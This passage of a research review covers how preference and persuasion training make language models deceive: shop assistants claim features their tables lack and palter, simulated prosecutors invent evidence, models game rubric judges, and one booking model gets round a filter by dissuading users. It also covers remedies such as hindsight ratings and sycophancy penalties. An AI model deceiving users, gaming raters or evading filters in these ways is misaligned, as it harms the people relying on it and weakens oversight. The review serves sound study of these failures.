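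In booking assistance, the filter stopped false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This closely resembles the "nearest unblocked strategy" pattern, in which a search moves to the most similar plan that a prohibition doesn't cover. Asking about the weather is also a much more ambiguous way to influence someone than falsely confirming a booking.

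But the standard in this case was clear. The filter's instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error counted as deception. The filtering model also had access to the error. An informed person would probably class a remark about the weather as deception if it hid a failed booking. The filter, an automated rater, made an error of judgement when it missed this violation.

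### A shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues built a simulated marketplace in which they could measure exactly how much a customer gained or lost. Each customer chooses among three products of the same kind, such as televisions. Every product has eight features, and a table lists each one as good, bad or unspecified. Only the assistant can see the table, though the customer sometimes sees the prices. The customer needs one particular feature and usually wants the cheapest product that has it.

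Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. For each training example, it read conversations with two stores' assistants and chose the more satisfactory one. The team used 10,000 of these choices to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as shop assistants. They also computed a true utility for each visit: 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions with the right resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one gives a utility of 0.77.

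During training, satisfaction rose and utility fell. With the classic recipe, Llama-2-7B ended with average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and average utility of −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase gives negative utility, at least 71 percent of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same divergence.

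The simulated customers were told to give the lowest satisfaction rating if the chatbot had "provided misleading or incorrect information". They gave high ratings to chatbots that did this, almost entirely by mistake, because they couldn't see the table.

Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small test. A simulator that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6 percent of the time. The team also tested their trained assistants on people and tried delaying the rating until customers had learned what they had bought.

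### Falsehoods and half-truths

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the marketplace assistants told their customers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In 3,600 scenarios, the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table gives the share of replies in which the assistant claimed this product had the required feature.

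| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8B, before → after | Llama-2-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

The three situations were equally common. The share of Llama-3-8B's positive claims that its table supported fell from about 73 percent before training to about 39 percent afterwards. When the feature was unspecified, the odds of a positive claim rose about twentyfold. In the formula from the theory section, a reward gap of 1 at strength 3 would produce the same increase.

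When the researchers separately asked a trained model whether a product had the feature, its answers matched the table better than its sales talk did, so the models had not simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues measure this gap with an index equal to one minus the strength of the correlation between what the model appears to believe and what it claims. The index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. It uses the probability of a one-word answer as a rough measure of the model's belief.

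Claims that a product had a feature it was known to lack became almost six times as common in Llama-3-8B after training. If training had moved the assistants toward the unclear zone, such clear violations should have become rarer. Rater error explains the rise much better, because customers had no way to check these claims before rating the conversation. Future work could test whether assistants also misstate prices that the customer can see. Rater error predicts that they would not.

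### More paltering, and what it cost

Liang and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to label four faults in the assistants' replies. They report that paltering (misleading with selective truths) also rose, by 57.8 percent, as did unverified claims by 55.6 percent, empty rhetoric (fluent praise without content) by 39.8 percent and weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "many experts") by 26.8 percent.

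They do not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases, and they show the starting rates only as bars in a chart. Their error estimates suggest percentage points. The effect of a fault is hard to estimate when few replies have it, so the fall in the standard error for empty rhetoric, from 0.10 before training to 0.03 after, is consistent with the fault going from rare to common. If empty rhetoric had become only 40 percent more frequent, the standard error should have fallen by about a sixth at most, all else being equal. Increases this large are also specific to the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the four faults rose by 8 to 10 percent.

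To estimate the harm of each fault, the researchers used a regression that predicted the customer's true utility from the four labels:

| Fault | Difference in utility before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |

After training, utility was 0.89 lower when a reply contained paltering than when a similarly labeled reply did not, nearly twice the earlier difference. The regression does not show that paltering caused all of this loss. The trained assistant may have paltered mainly when the cheapest product was unsuitable, which is when customers lose most.

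Much of the paltering in the marketplace seems to have been a clear violation too, so its growth may not be evidence for boundary-seeking. Paltering was borderline in the laptop story because the customer never asked about the battery, whereas every marketplace customer asks about the feature they need. In one example, a customer insisted on a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the table didn't specify the filter type of the cheapest model. The trained assistant recommended that model as an option that "may meet your requirement", praised its price and design, and never mentioned that the filter type was unknown. It also called the vacuum a popular choice, which nothing in its information supported. Most informed people would probably call this misleading.

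The labels themselves are uncertain. Liang and colleagues had 1,200 people apply them to replies from the broader set of scenarios, with ten people judging each combination of reply and fault. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values were 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. If half of all judgements are "yes", two people would disagree 50 percent of the time by chance, and about 44.5 percent of the time at an alpha of 0.11.

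Such low agreement suggests that the categories are vague, but missing information may explain part of it. The participants saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the assistant's private information, so it was hard for them to tell whether a reply left out something important.

The automated judge matched the majority on 90 percent of replies for unverified claims but only 70 percent for paltering. When another 300 people read the judge's reasoning first, they agreed with it at least about 90 percent of the time, though the explanations probably influenced them. The figures for false claims about features are more reliable than those for paltering because they come from comparing a statement with a table.

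### Competing for an audience

In the marketplace, the assistant knew things that the customer did not, and the customer had to rely on its answers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied one-way messages that compete for an audience's choice. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages about the same subject. (One of the sample characters is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

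El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. The table shows the results of this second version, with GPT-4o judging whether each message had a problem.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or invented claims | Other problem |
|---|---|---|---|
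| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist language, 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist language, 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Unsafe encouragement, 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Unsafe encouragement, 1.0% → 1.4% |

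These changes look larger in the abstract, which reports relative increases. Disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts, which the abstract gives as a 188.6 percent rise. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of Llama's pitches, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024, which it gives as a 14 percent rise. The abstract pairs this second rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales that came from the other version of the training. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation and populism.

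Llama's sales win rate rose by about six percentage points. By GPT-4o's labels, nearly all of the gain came from acceptable pitches, with a few more false claims as a by-product. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, those pitches would have added well under one percentage point to the win rate.

People also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing them in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons across 49 pairs, close to the simulated result. Only 38 people made these choices, so the result is less certain than the number of choices suggests. El and Zou did not test whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular, or whether they would have penalized them after reading the product description.

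GPT-4o's test for disinformation was crude. It flagged any number that did not appear in the source, so it would count a correct figure from elsewhere as disinformation and miss a false statement that contained no numbers. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. With this audience, election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose with both audiences.

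Populist language, such as a promise to "fight for the people", is a plausible example of borderline influence, since informed people disagree about whether it is fair campaigning. It increased in every version of the election experiment. This increase partly fits boundary-seeking, but boundary-seeking should also have made clear violations rarer, and they stayed level on average or rose. The simulated voters also never reconsidered their choices, so the experiment cannot show whether people would reject populist appeals on reflection.

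The untrained model's sales pitch for a watch case made no claim about the case's material. After one kind of training, the pitch included the vague phrase "high-quality materials", and after the other, it described the case as silicone, which the product description did not support. El and Zou call the vague phrase a gray area. It shows what a move toward borderline persuasion might look like, but they did not count how often such phrases appeared.

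### Rewarding a change of mind

Some researchers reward persuasion directly. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that measures a simulated listener's beliefs after every turn and rewards the change. Its rate of full acceptance was 16.7 percentage points higher than that of the strongest method that rewarded only the final outcome.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of rewarding models for persuasion. They trained Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another model as the juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, so the experiments tested belief change rather than approval. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented facts easy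 to identify.

With a stubborn juror, who began at 10 percent, the smaller model's average result rose from 59 to 96 percent after 100 training steps, while fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By then, nearly every trial with the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73 percent of trials with a neutral juror. The trained models also used more coercive language, such as "I urge you to update your belief". That phrase suits a simulated juror who must report a number after every turn, but it might do little to persuade a person.

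Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 trials and found that logical argument was associated with larger changes in belief, as were misrepresentation, coercion and false information. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from the others, so training could favor whichever effective method was easiest to find.

Unlike the shop assistants, later versions of the trained prosecutors were also worse than earlier ones at recognizing the same fabricated claims as unsupported, even when the researchers asked outside the courtroom role. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them persuade more honestly. The best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a small amount of training on clean examples, and penalties for unacceptable strategies.

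## What changes when raters know more or follow a clearer rule

Customers in the simulated shop rated each assistant before they could find out whether their purchase suited them. As a remedy, Liang and colleagues also tested letting customers see the outcome before rating, then training on those ratings. This gives raters more information but no new rule, so it is a fairly direct test of how much rater error contributes.

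### Rating the outcome

The foresight and hindsight values of a customer's purchase are averages of the same quantity over different beliefs:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \,\sim\, \text{customer's belief}}\left[U(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \,\sim\, \text{outcome model}}\left[U(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as whether the television she chose has 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is what her choice is worth to her in that state. Suppose the choice is worth 1 if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant has made her 90 percent sure that it does, the foresight value is 0.8, whether or not she is right. If she is wrong, the hindsight value is −1. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by sounding certain, but it has to lead her to a better choice to raise the hindsight value.

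Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones for the sake of training would be hard to justify. After the simulated customer makes her choice, an outcome model predicts the result, and she sees that prediction before she rates the service.

Even an inaccurate outcome model can remove the incentive to mislead, because the conversation is not part of its input and its errors therefore do not depend on what the assistant said. With Llama-2-7B as the assistant, average utility was +0.18 after this training, versus −0.71 after training on immediate ratings. Utility was still +0.12 when the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes instead of a model ten times larger.

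The method also depends on how much the customer sees of what happens later before she rates the assistant. A laptop buyer who gives her rating on the second day, for example, may not yet have taken a long train journey. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from cutting off her view early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps she observes. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and each step counts 90 percent as much as the one before, the estimated difference between two assistants can be off by as much as 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

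### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and used one of the assistants to choose among three products or buy nothing. Participants picked from a few fixed questions, read the assistant's pre-generated replies, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it.

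| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | Average utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two assistants' ratings differed by only 0.05 points, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. Judging from the averages and spreads of utility, about half of the people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings bought a product without the feature they needed, compared with roughly a tenth of those who used the other assistant.

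Approval fell when people learned a fact, but the ratings of an assistant trained on informed approval held up when people learned the same fact. Rater error predicts both results. The fall among buyers was probably larger than the average of 1.09 points, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new and had little reason to change their rating.

The study provides much less evidence about vague standards. Participants learned a fact about a product, but nobody asked them whether the assistant had influenced them acceptably. They did not see the assistant's private table, so a disappointed buyer could not tell whether the assistant had lied, guessed or made a mistake. She might have lowered her rating because she objected to the assistant's method or because she had the wrong television.

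Participants also had little time to reflect. The median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes, so the second rating came almost immediately after the first. The second rating measured what people say when they know more, which is only part of considered judgement.

Hindsight training reduced the failures that customers could see after buying, but some misleading advice remained. In one example, a simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant recommended a $950 model as the only one that had them, although a $770 model did too. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the claim was also false. The customer bought the $950 model, and hindsight would have shown her that its racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper model had them. Showing her the other products' features would expose the false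 claim. Liang and colleagues also tested a version with full information, which aligned satisfaction with utility.

The effect extended somewhat beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model's average accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 43 percent after training on immediate ratings and 50 percent after training on hindsight ratings. Sycophancy changed little. On a test of how much answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the scores were 68.5, 70.0 and 66.7 percent, in the same order.

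### Helping raters check facts

When outcomes are not available, even in simulation, a developer could instead help raters examine the reply itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences taken from replies by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters working alone were right 75.1 percent of the time. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7 percent of the time, but did worse than people on the sentences it was least confident about.

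The team then used 280 of those difficult sentences to compare ways of helping raters. Unaided raters were right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. This was the only kind of help that clearly improved overall accuracy.

Help that included the fact-checker's conclusions made raters less accurate when those conclusions were wrong. When raters saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86 percent on sentences it had judged correctly, but fell significantly below the unaided level on sentences it had misjudged. With only the evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the fact-checker was right and did not fall where it was wrong. An AI assistant can therefore introduce new rater errors, because raters may defer to its argument just as they defer to the reply they are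 supposed to check.

Raters also improved with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool later, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, though some of this may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. Raters may need a different kind of help once they become skilled.

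*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people checking claims with AI support, also found that explanations built around specific evidence did not increase participants' reliance on wrong advice compared with giving no explanation, but it warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. The experiment on reading questions described earlier gives some reason to take this warning seriously, since selective quotations were part of what convinced its raters.

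This kind of fact-checking would do little to catch the laptop answer's omission of battery life. Jain and colleagues' raters judged one sentence at a time, and every sentence about the laptop's screen, weight and price is true. To notice the omission, a rater needs to know what a complete answer would contain. The team also did not train a model on the improved ratings, so the experiment shows that raters make fewer errors with good evidence, but not how training on their ratings would change a model.

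### Penalizing agreement

Developers can also leave the raters alone and write a rule into the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtract a sycophancy score from the ordinary reward:

$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $S$ is the sycophancy score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations as input. Papadatos and Freedman trained it on about 400 labeled examples. Using only examples of people agreeing or disagreeing with opinions made the probe penalize all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round, so the researchers added questions with known answers and labeled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

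They tested the penalty on feedback about 300 poems. A language model commented on each poem without knowing the user's opinion, then again after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. They measured sycophancy as the gap between how often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem and how often it did when the user claimed to dislike it. They then used UltraRM, a public reward model, to pick the best of up to 32 comments. Picking from more comments widened the gap without the penalty but narrowed it with the penalty.

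With another reward model, Starling-RM, selection reduced the gap even without a penalty, and adding a penalty reduced it faster. This fits the earlier finding that the same pressure can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the reward.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, it gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training. In the notation of the theory section, the penalty for a given prompt is

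$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $s$ is the strength of optimization and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. In the earlier example, agreement earned 1 point more than correction and training raised it from 30 to 54 percent. The formula gives a penalty of exactly 1, which keeps agreement at 30 percent. If training would reduce agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

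The result is minimal and may disappoint users, since a model that already agreed with false beliefs 30 percent of the time continues to do so. A developer who wants the model to be less sycophantic than it was at the start must use a larger penalty. In the example, a penalty of 2 would reduce agreement to about 14 percent. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single one for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps average agreement steady but allows agreement to rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

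Either version needs a detector to determine whether the user's belief is false and whether the reply endorses it. Shapira and colleagues point out that people often express a stance through selective framing, which makes soft endorsement hard to distinguish from neutrality. Training can then favor endorsements of false beliefs that the detector misses.

Suppose 10 percent of a starting model's replies openly endorse a false belief, 20 percent endorse it softly, and 70 percent correct it. Both kinds of endorsement score 1 point higher than correction, the strength is 1, and the detector recognizes only open endorsement.

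| Replies | Starting model | After training, no penalty | After training, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open endorsement | 10% | 18% | 3% |
| Soft endorsement | 20% | 36% | 42% |
| Correction | 70% | 46% | 55% |

The penalty makes the model more accurate than it would have been without one and makes clear violations rarer, but it also makes soft endorsement more common. This shift toward subtler violations looks like boundary-seeking. The cause is a detector error if informed people would firmly reject the soft endorsements too, but if they would disagree with one another about them, the penalty has pushed the model into the unclear zone.

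*One Bias After Another* also gives reason for caution about simple detectors. It reports an attempt to remove biases from reward models by deleting one direction at a time from their activations. This worked reasonably well for biases about length, hedging and answer order, but the paper classes sycophancy among the biases that resist such a correction. Papadatos and Freedman's result is compatible with this because they subtract a score and leave the activations intact. Still, a probe that works on poems might miss forms of sycophancy that the reward model represents differently.

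### Training on written rules

Several experiments train models using rubrics, written criteria that a judge, usually another language model, applies to each reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the rubrics but kept the judge the same. Their small Llama model became slightly more sycophantic under rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from instructions that never mentioned sycophancy, but in the one for social harmony it told the judge to favor replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

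The gap between these rubrics and their opposites grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and about three at the end of training, when it was still growing. A neutral judge produced a model that fell between the two. The content of a rule therefore affects the model's behavior even when the judge has the same information. But a rubric that favors supportiveness may be just as clear as one that opposes it, so this experiment does not show how a rule's vagueness affects the model.

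*From Constitutions to Control* comes closer to testing a clearer rule. Its researchers turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. Three language models judged replies according to the principles, and the researchers estimated how much weight each model's judgements gave to each criterion. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, as already described, about zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The principles were evidently general enough for the three judges to reward different things, though the judges may also have misapplied them.

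The researchers then added an explicit penalty for sycophancy. A grader scored each reply by comparing it with the model's reply to the same request without the user's opinion. This avoids penalizing sincere agreement, which the model would have expressed anyway. The researchers used the resulting reward to select replies commenting on poems and mathematical solutions, and fine-tuned all three models on those replies.

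With larger penalties, a model's ratings of the same text depended substantially less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. This also held for arguments, which the training had not included. Some difference remained, partly because the grader was imprecise. The researchers chose from fixed sets of replies instead of using reinforcement learning, so they could not see whether a model under stronger pressure would find ways around the grader.

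This is good evidence that a specific, enforced rule can reduce sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the original rule's vagueness caused it. The penalty changed how much sycophancy counted. Testing the effect of vagueness would require changing how precisely the rule defines sycophancy.

A precise rule can also leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate this problem from errors by the judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to judge each answer against a checklist for that question. A panel of three leading models then applied the same checklists to the answers.

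The team measured judge error as the share of the trained model's newly credited checklist items that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. In about a third of all such errors, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated.

Some problems remained even with the strong judge. When the panel used the checklists, it preferred the trained model's answers to medical questions over the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the checklists, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

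The checklists probably explain much of this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. A better judge made fewer errors in applying these rules but could not add the missing ones. The rules were clear enough, so this was not boundary-seeking. For the laptop answer, a checklist that covered only the screen, weight and price would be clear but would still reward leaving out the battery.

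Judges also bring their own biases to a written rule. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise, and lists sycophancy among the biases. Training can therefore raise the score by appealing to the biases, without improving quality. A partial remedy is to make the target less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, which made the rewards harder to exploit. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best.

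### Varying only the clarity of the rule

None of these experiments varies how clearly a rule is written while giving raters the same information. So if misleading replies become less common after a rule change, the cause could be clearer wording, a stricter standard or a reminder to look for something raters had missed.

The simulated shop would be a good place to run one. Researchers could give every product a list of flaws, each with a published severity score. To give all raters the same facts, they would show each rater the whole list before the rating, mark the flaws that the assistant had left out, and ask a question to confirm that the rater had understood the list.

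Half of the raters, chosen at random, would receive a vague instruction, such as "reject answers that mislead the customer." The others would receive an exact one, such as "reject any answer that leaves out a flaw with a seriousness score above 6." A pilot study would set that threshold so that both groups accepted about the same share of answers overall. This matters because clear rules are often stricter, and a stricter rule could reduce selective answers even if vagueness did not cause them. Some raters should also judge the same answers twice, to separate stable disagreement from carelessness.

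The researchers would then train copies of one model on each group's ratings, at several strengths. If boundary-seeking occurs, then as training gets stronger, the model trained under the vague rule should make fewer plainly false claims but leave out more moderately serious flaws, where informed raters disagree. The model trained under the exact rule might move right up to the threshold, but raters would agree about which of its answers were acceptable, and changing the threshold should change its behavior accordingly. If the vague rule instead led to answers that nearly everyone accepted, vagueness would be making the model cautious, which is possible in the toy model.

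Because these raters would have known every flaw from the start, researchers could also ask them two weeks later whether they still accepted how the assistant had recommended the product, separately from whether they would still buy it.

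## How training changes measured persuasiveness

The experiments described so far measured what people approve of and what models do to win approval. Persuasion trials instead measure changes in people's opinions, regardless of whether a sound argument or a trick caused them.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports a set of unusually large trials in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to argue for it. The persuasive effect was the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in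 the average condition. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

Every model was instructed to persuade, so the results show how persuasive a model can be on request. A model could get better at persuading on request without ever steering an ordinary user. The results also measure people's opinions on an issue, such as a tax or a housing policy, and don't assess how the model argued.

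### Selecting replies that change minds

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to increase the effect. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o for which they knew how each person's opinion had changed. The model learned to predict that change from the conversation up to a given reply. At each turn of a new conversation, a language model wrote several candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted change. There were 12 candidates in one experiment and 20 in another, according to the preprint of the same work (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). This is best-of-N selection based on predicted attitude change instead of predicted approval.

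On two open Llama models, the method added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Fine-tuning the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Commercial models gained little from the reward model. The average change was −0.08 points in one experiment and +0.80 in the next, or +0.63 when the researchers combined them, compared with a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Extra candidates help only if the replies vary. For example, if 5 percent of a model's replies contain an unusually effective argument, the chance of getting at least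 one such reply is 46 percent with 12 candidates and 64 percent with 20.

Unlike ordinary preference training, this reward did not measure approval. A participant might dislike a reply that changed her mind, or like one that did not. The gain shows that developers can make a model more persuasive by selecting for persuasiveness, as with the simulated jurors described earlier. Ordinary preference training would have a similar effect only if raters tended to approve of the replies that change minds most.

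### Two versions of GPT-4o

The comparison closest to everyday model development is between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as equal in size and different only in post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's initial training on text. In a direct comparison, the later version moved opinions 3.50 points further, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower.

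This difference is large. The researchers estimate from the trend across all the models that using 100 times more computing power for initial training would add 3.19 points, and seven months of changes to an existing product apparently had a slightly larger effect.

Human ratings may have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell. OpenAI did not disclose what it changed, and post-training includes much besides preference training. The later version may also have followed the instruction to persuade more effectively, or simply written more. With instructions to present facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. (It predates the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew because of sycophancy.)

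### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Some described a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. The instruction to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

To find out why, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version with web search scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the automated counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers, and the accuracy scores correlated at 0.84. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density accounted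 for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects among all conditions in the study.

Density explains less of the gain from the persuasion reward model. With selection, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, or 15 percent. The rest probably has other causes, such as a better choice of arguments or a more effective tone. Borderline tactics could also contribute, if training for persuasion pushes models toward them.

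A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), changed the amount a model could write. It compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of human persuaders. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters.

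The researchers then limited the models' replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters'. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The loss was about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the earlier trials, so extra claims may matter less once a conversation already contains many. The limit also left the models less room to explain each point and made people wait about a minute and a half for every reply, so the drop in claims may not account for the whole loss.

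Telling a model to present facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested this instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The instruction made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models considerably less persuasive. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised support for its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it.

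The effect also seems specific to opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, again found that information drove changes in attitude, but found no evidence that it led people to sign real petitions or give money. The models still raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, apparently by other means. A trial that measures only opinions could therefore miss the kind of influence that matters to a shopper or a donor.

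### True and false claims

In the 2025 trials, 81 percent of the models' claims scored above 50 for accuracy, but accuracy was often lower in conditions where the models were more persuasive.

| What changed | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
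| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to fabricate information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The instruction to present facts also made some models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62 percent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of ones it can state reliably. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average condition.

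The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. As the last row of the table shows, telling a model to fabricate did not increase its effect. This is a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The researchers also fitted a regression to the averages for all their conditions:

$$\text{attitude change} = a + b \times \text{all claims} + c \times \text{inaccurate claims}$$

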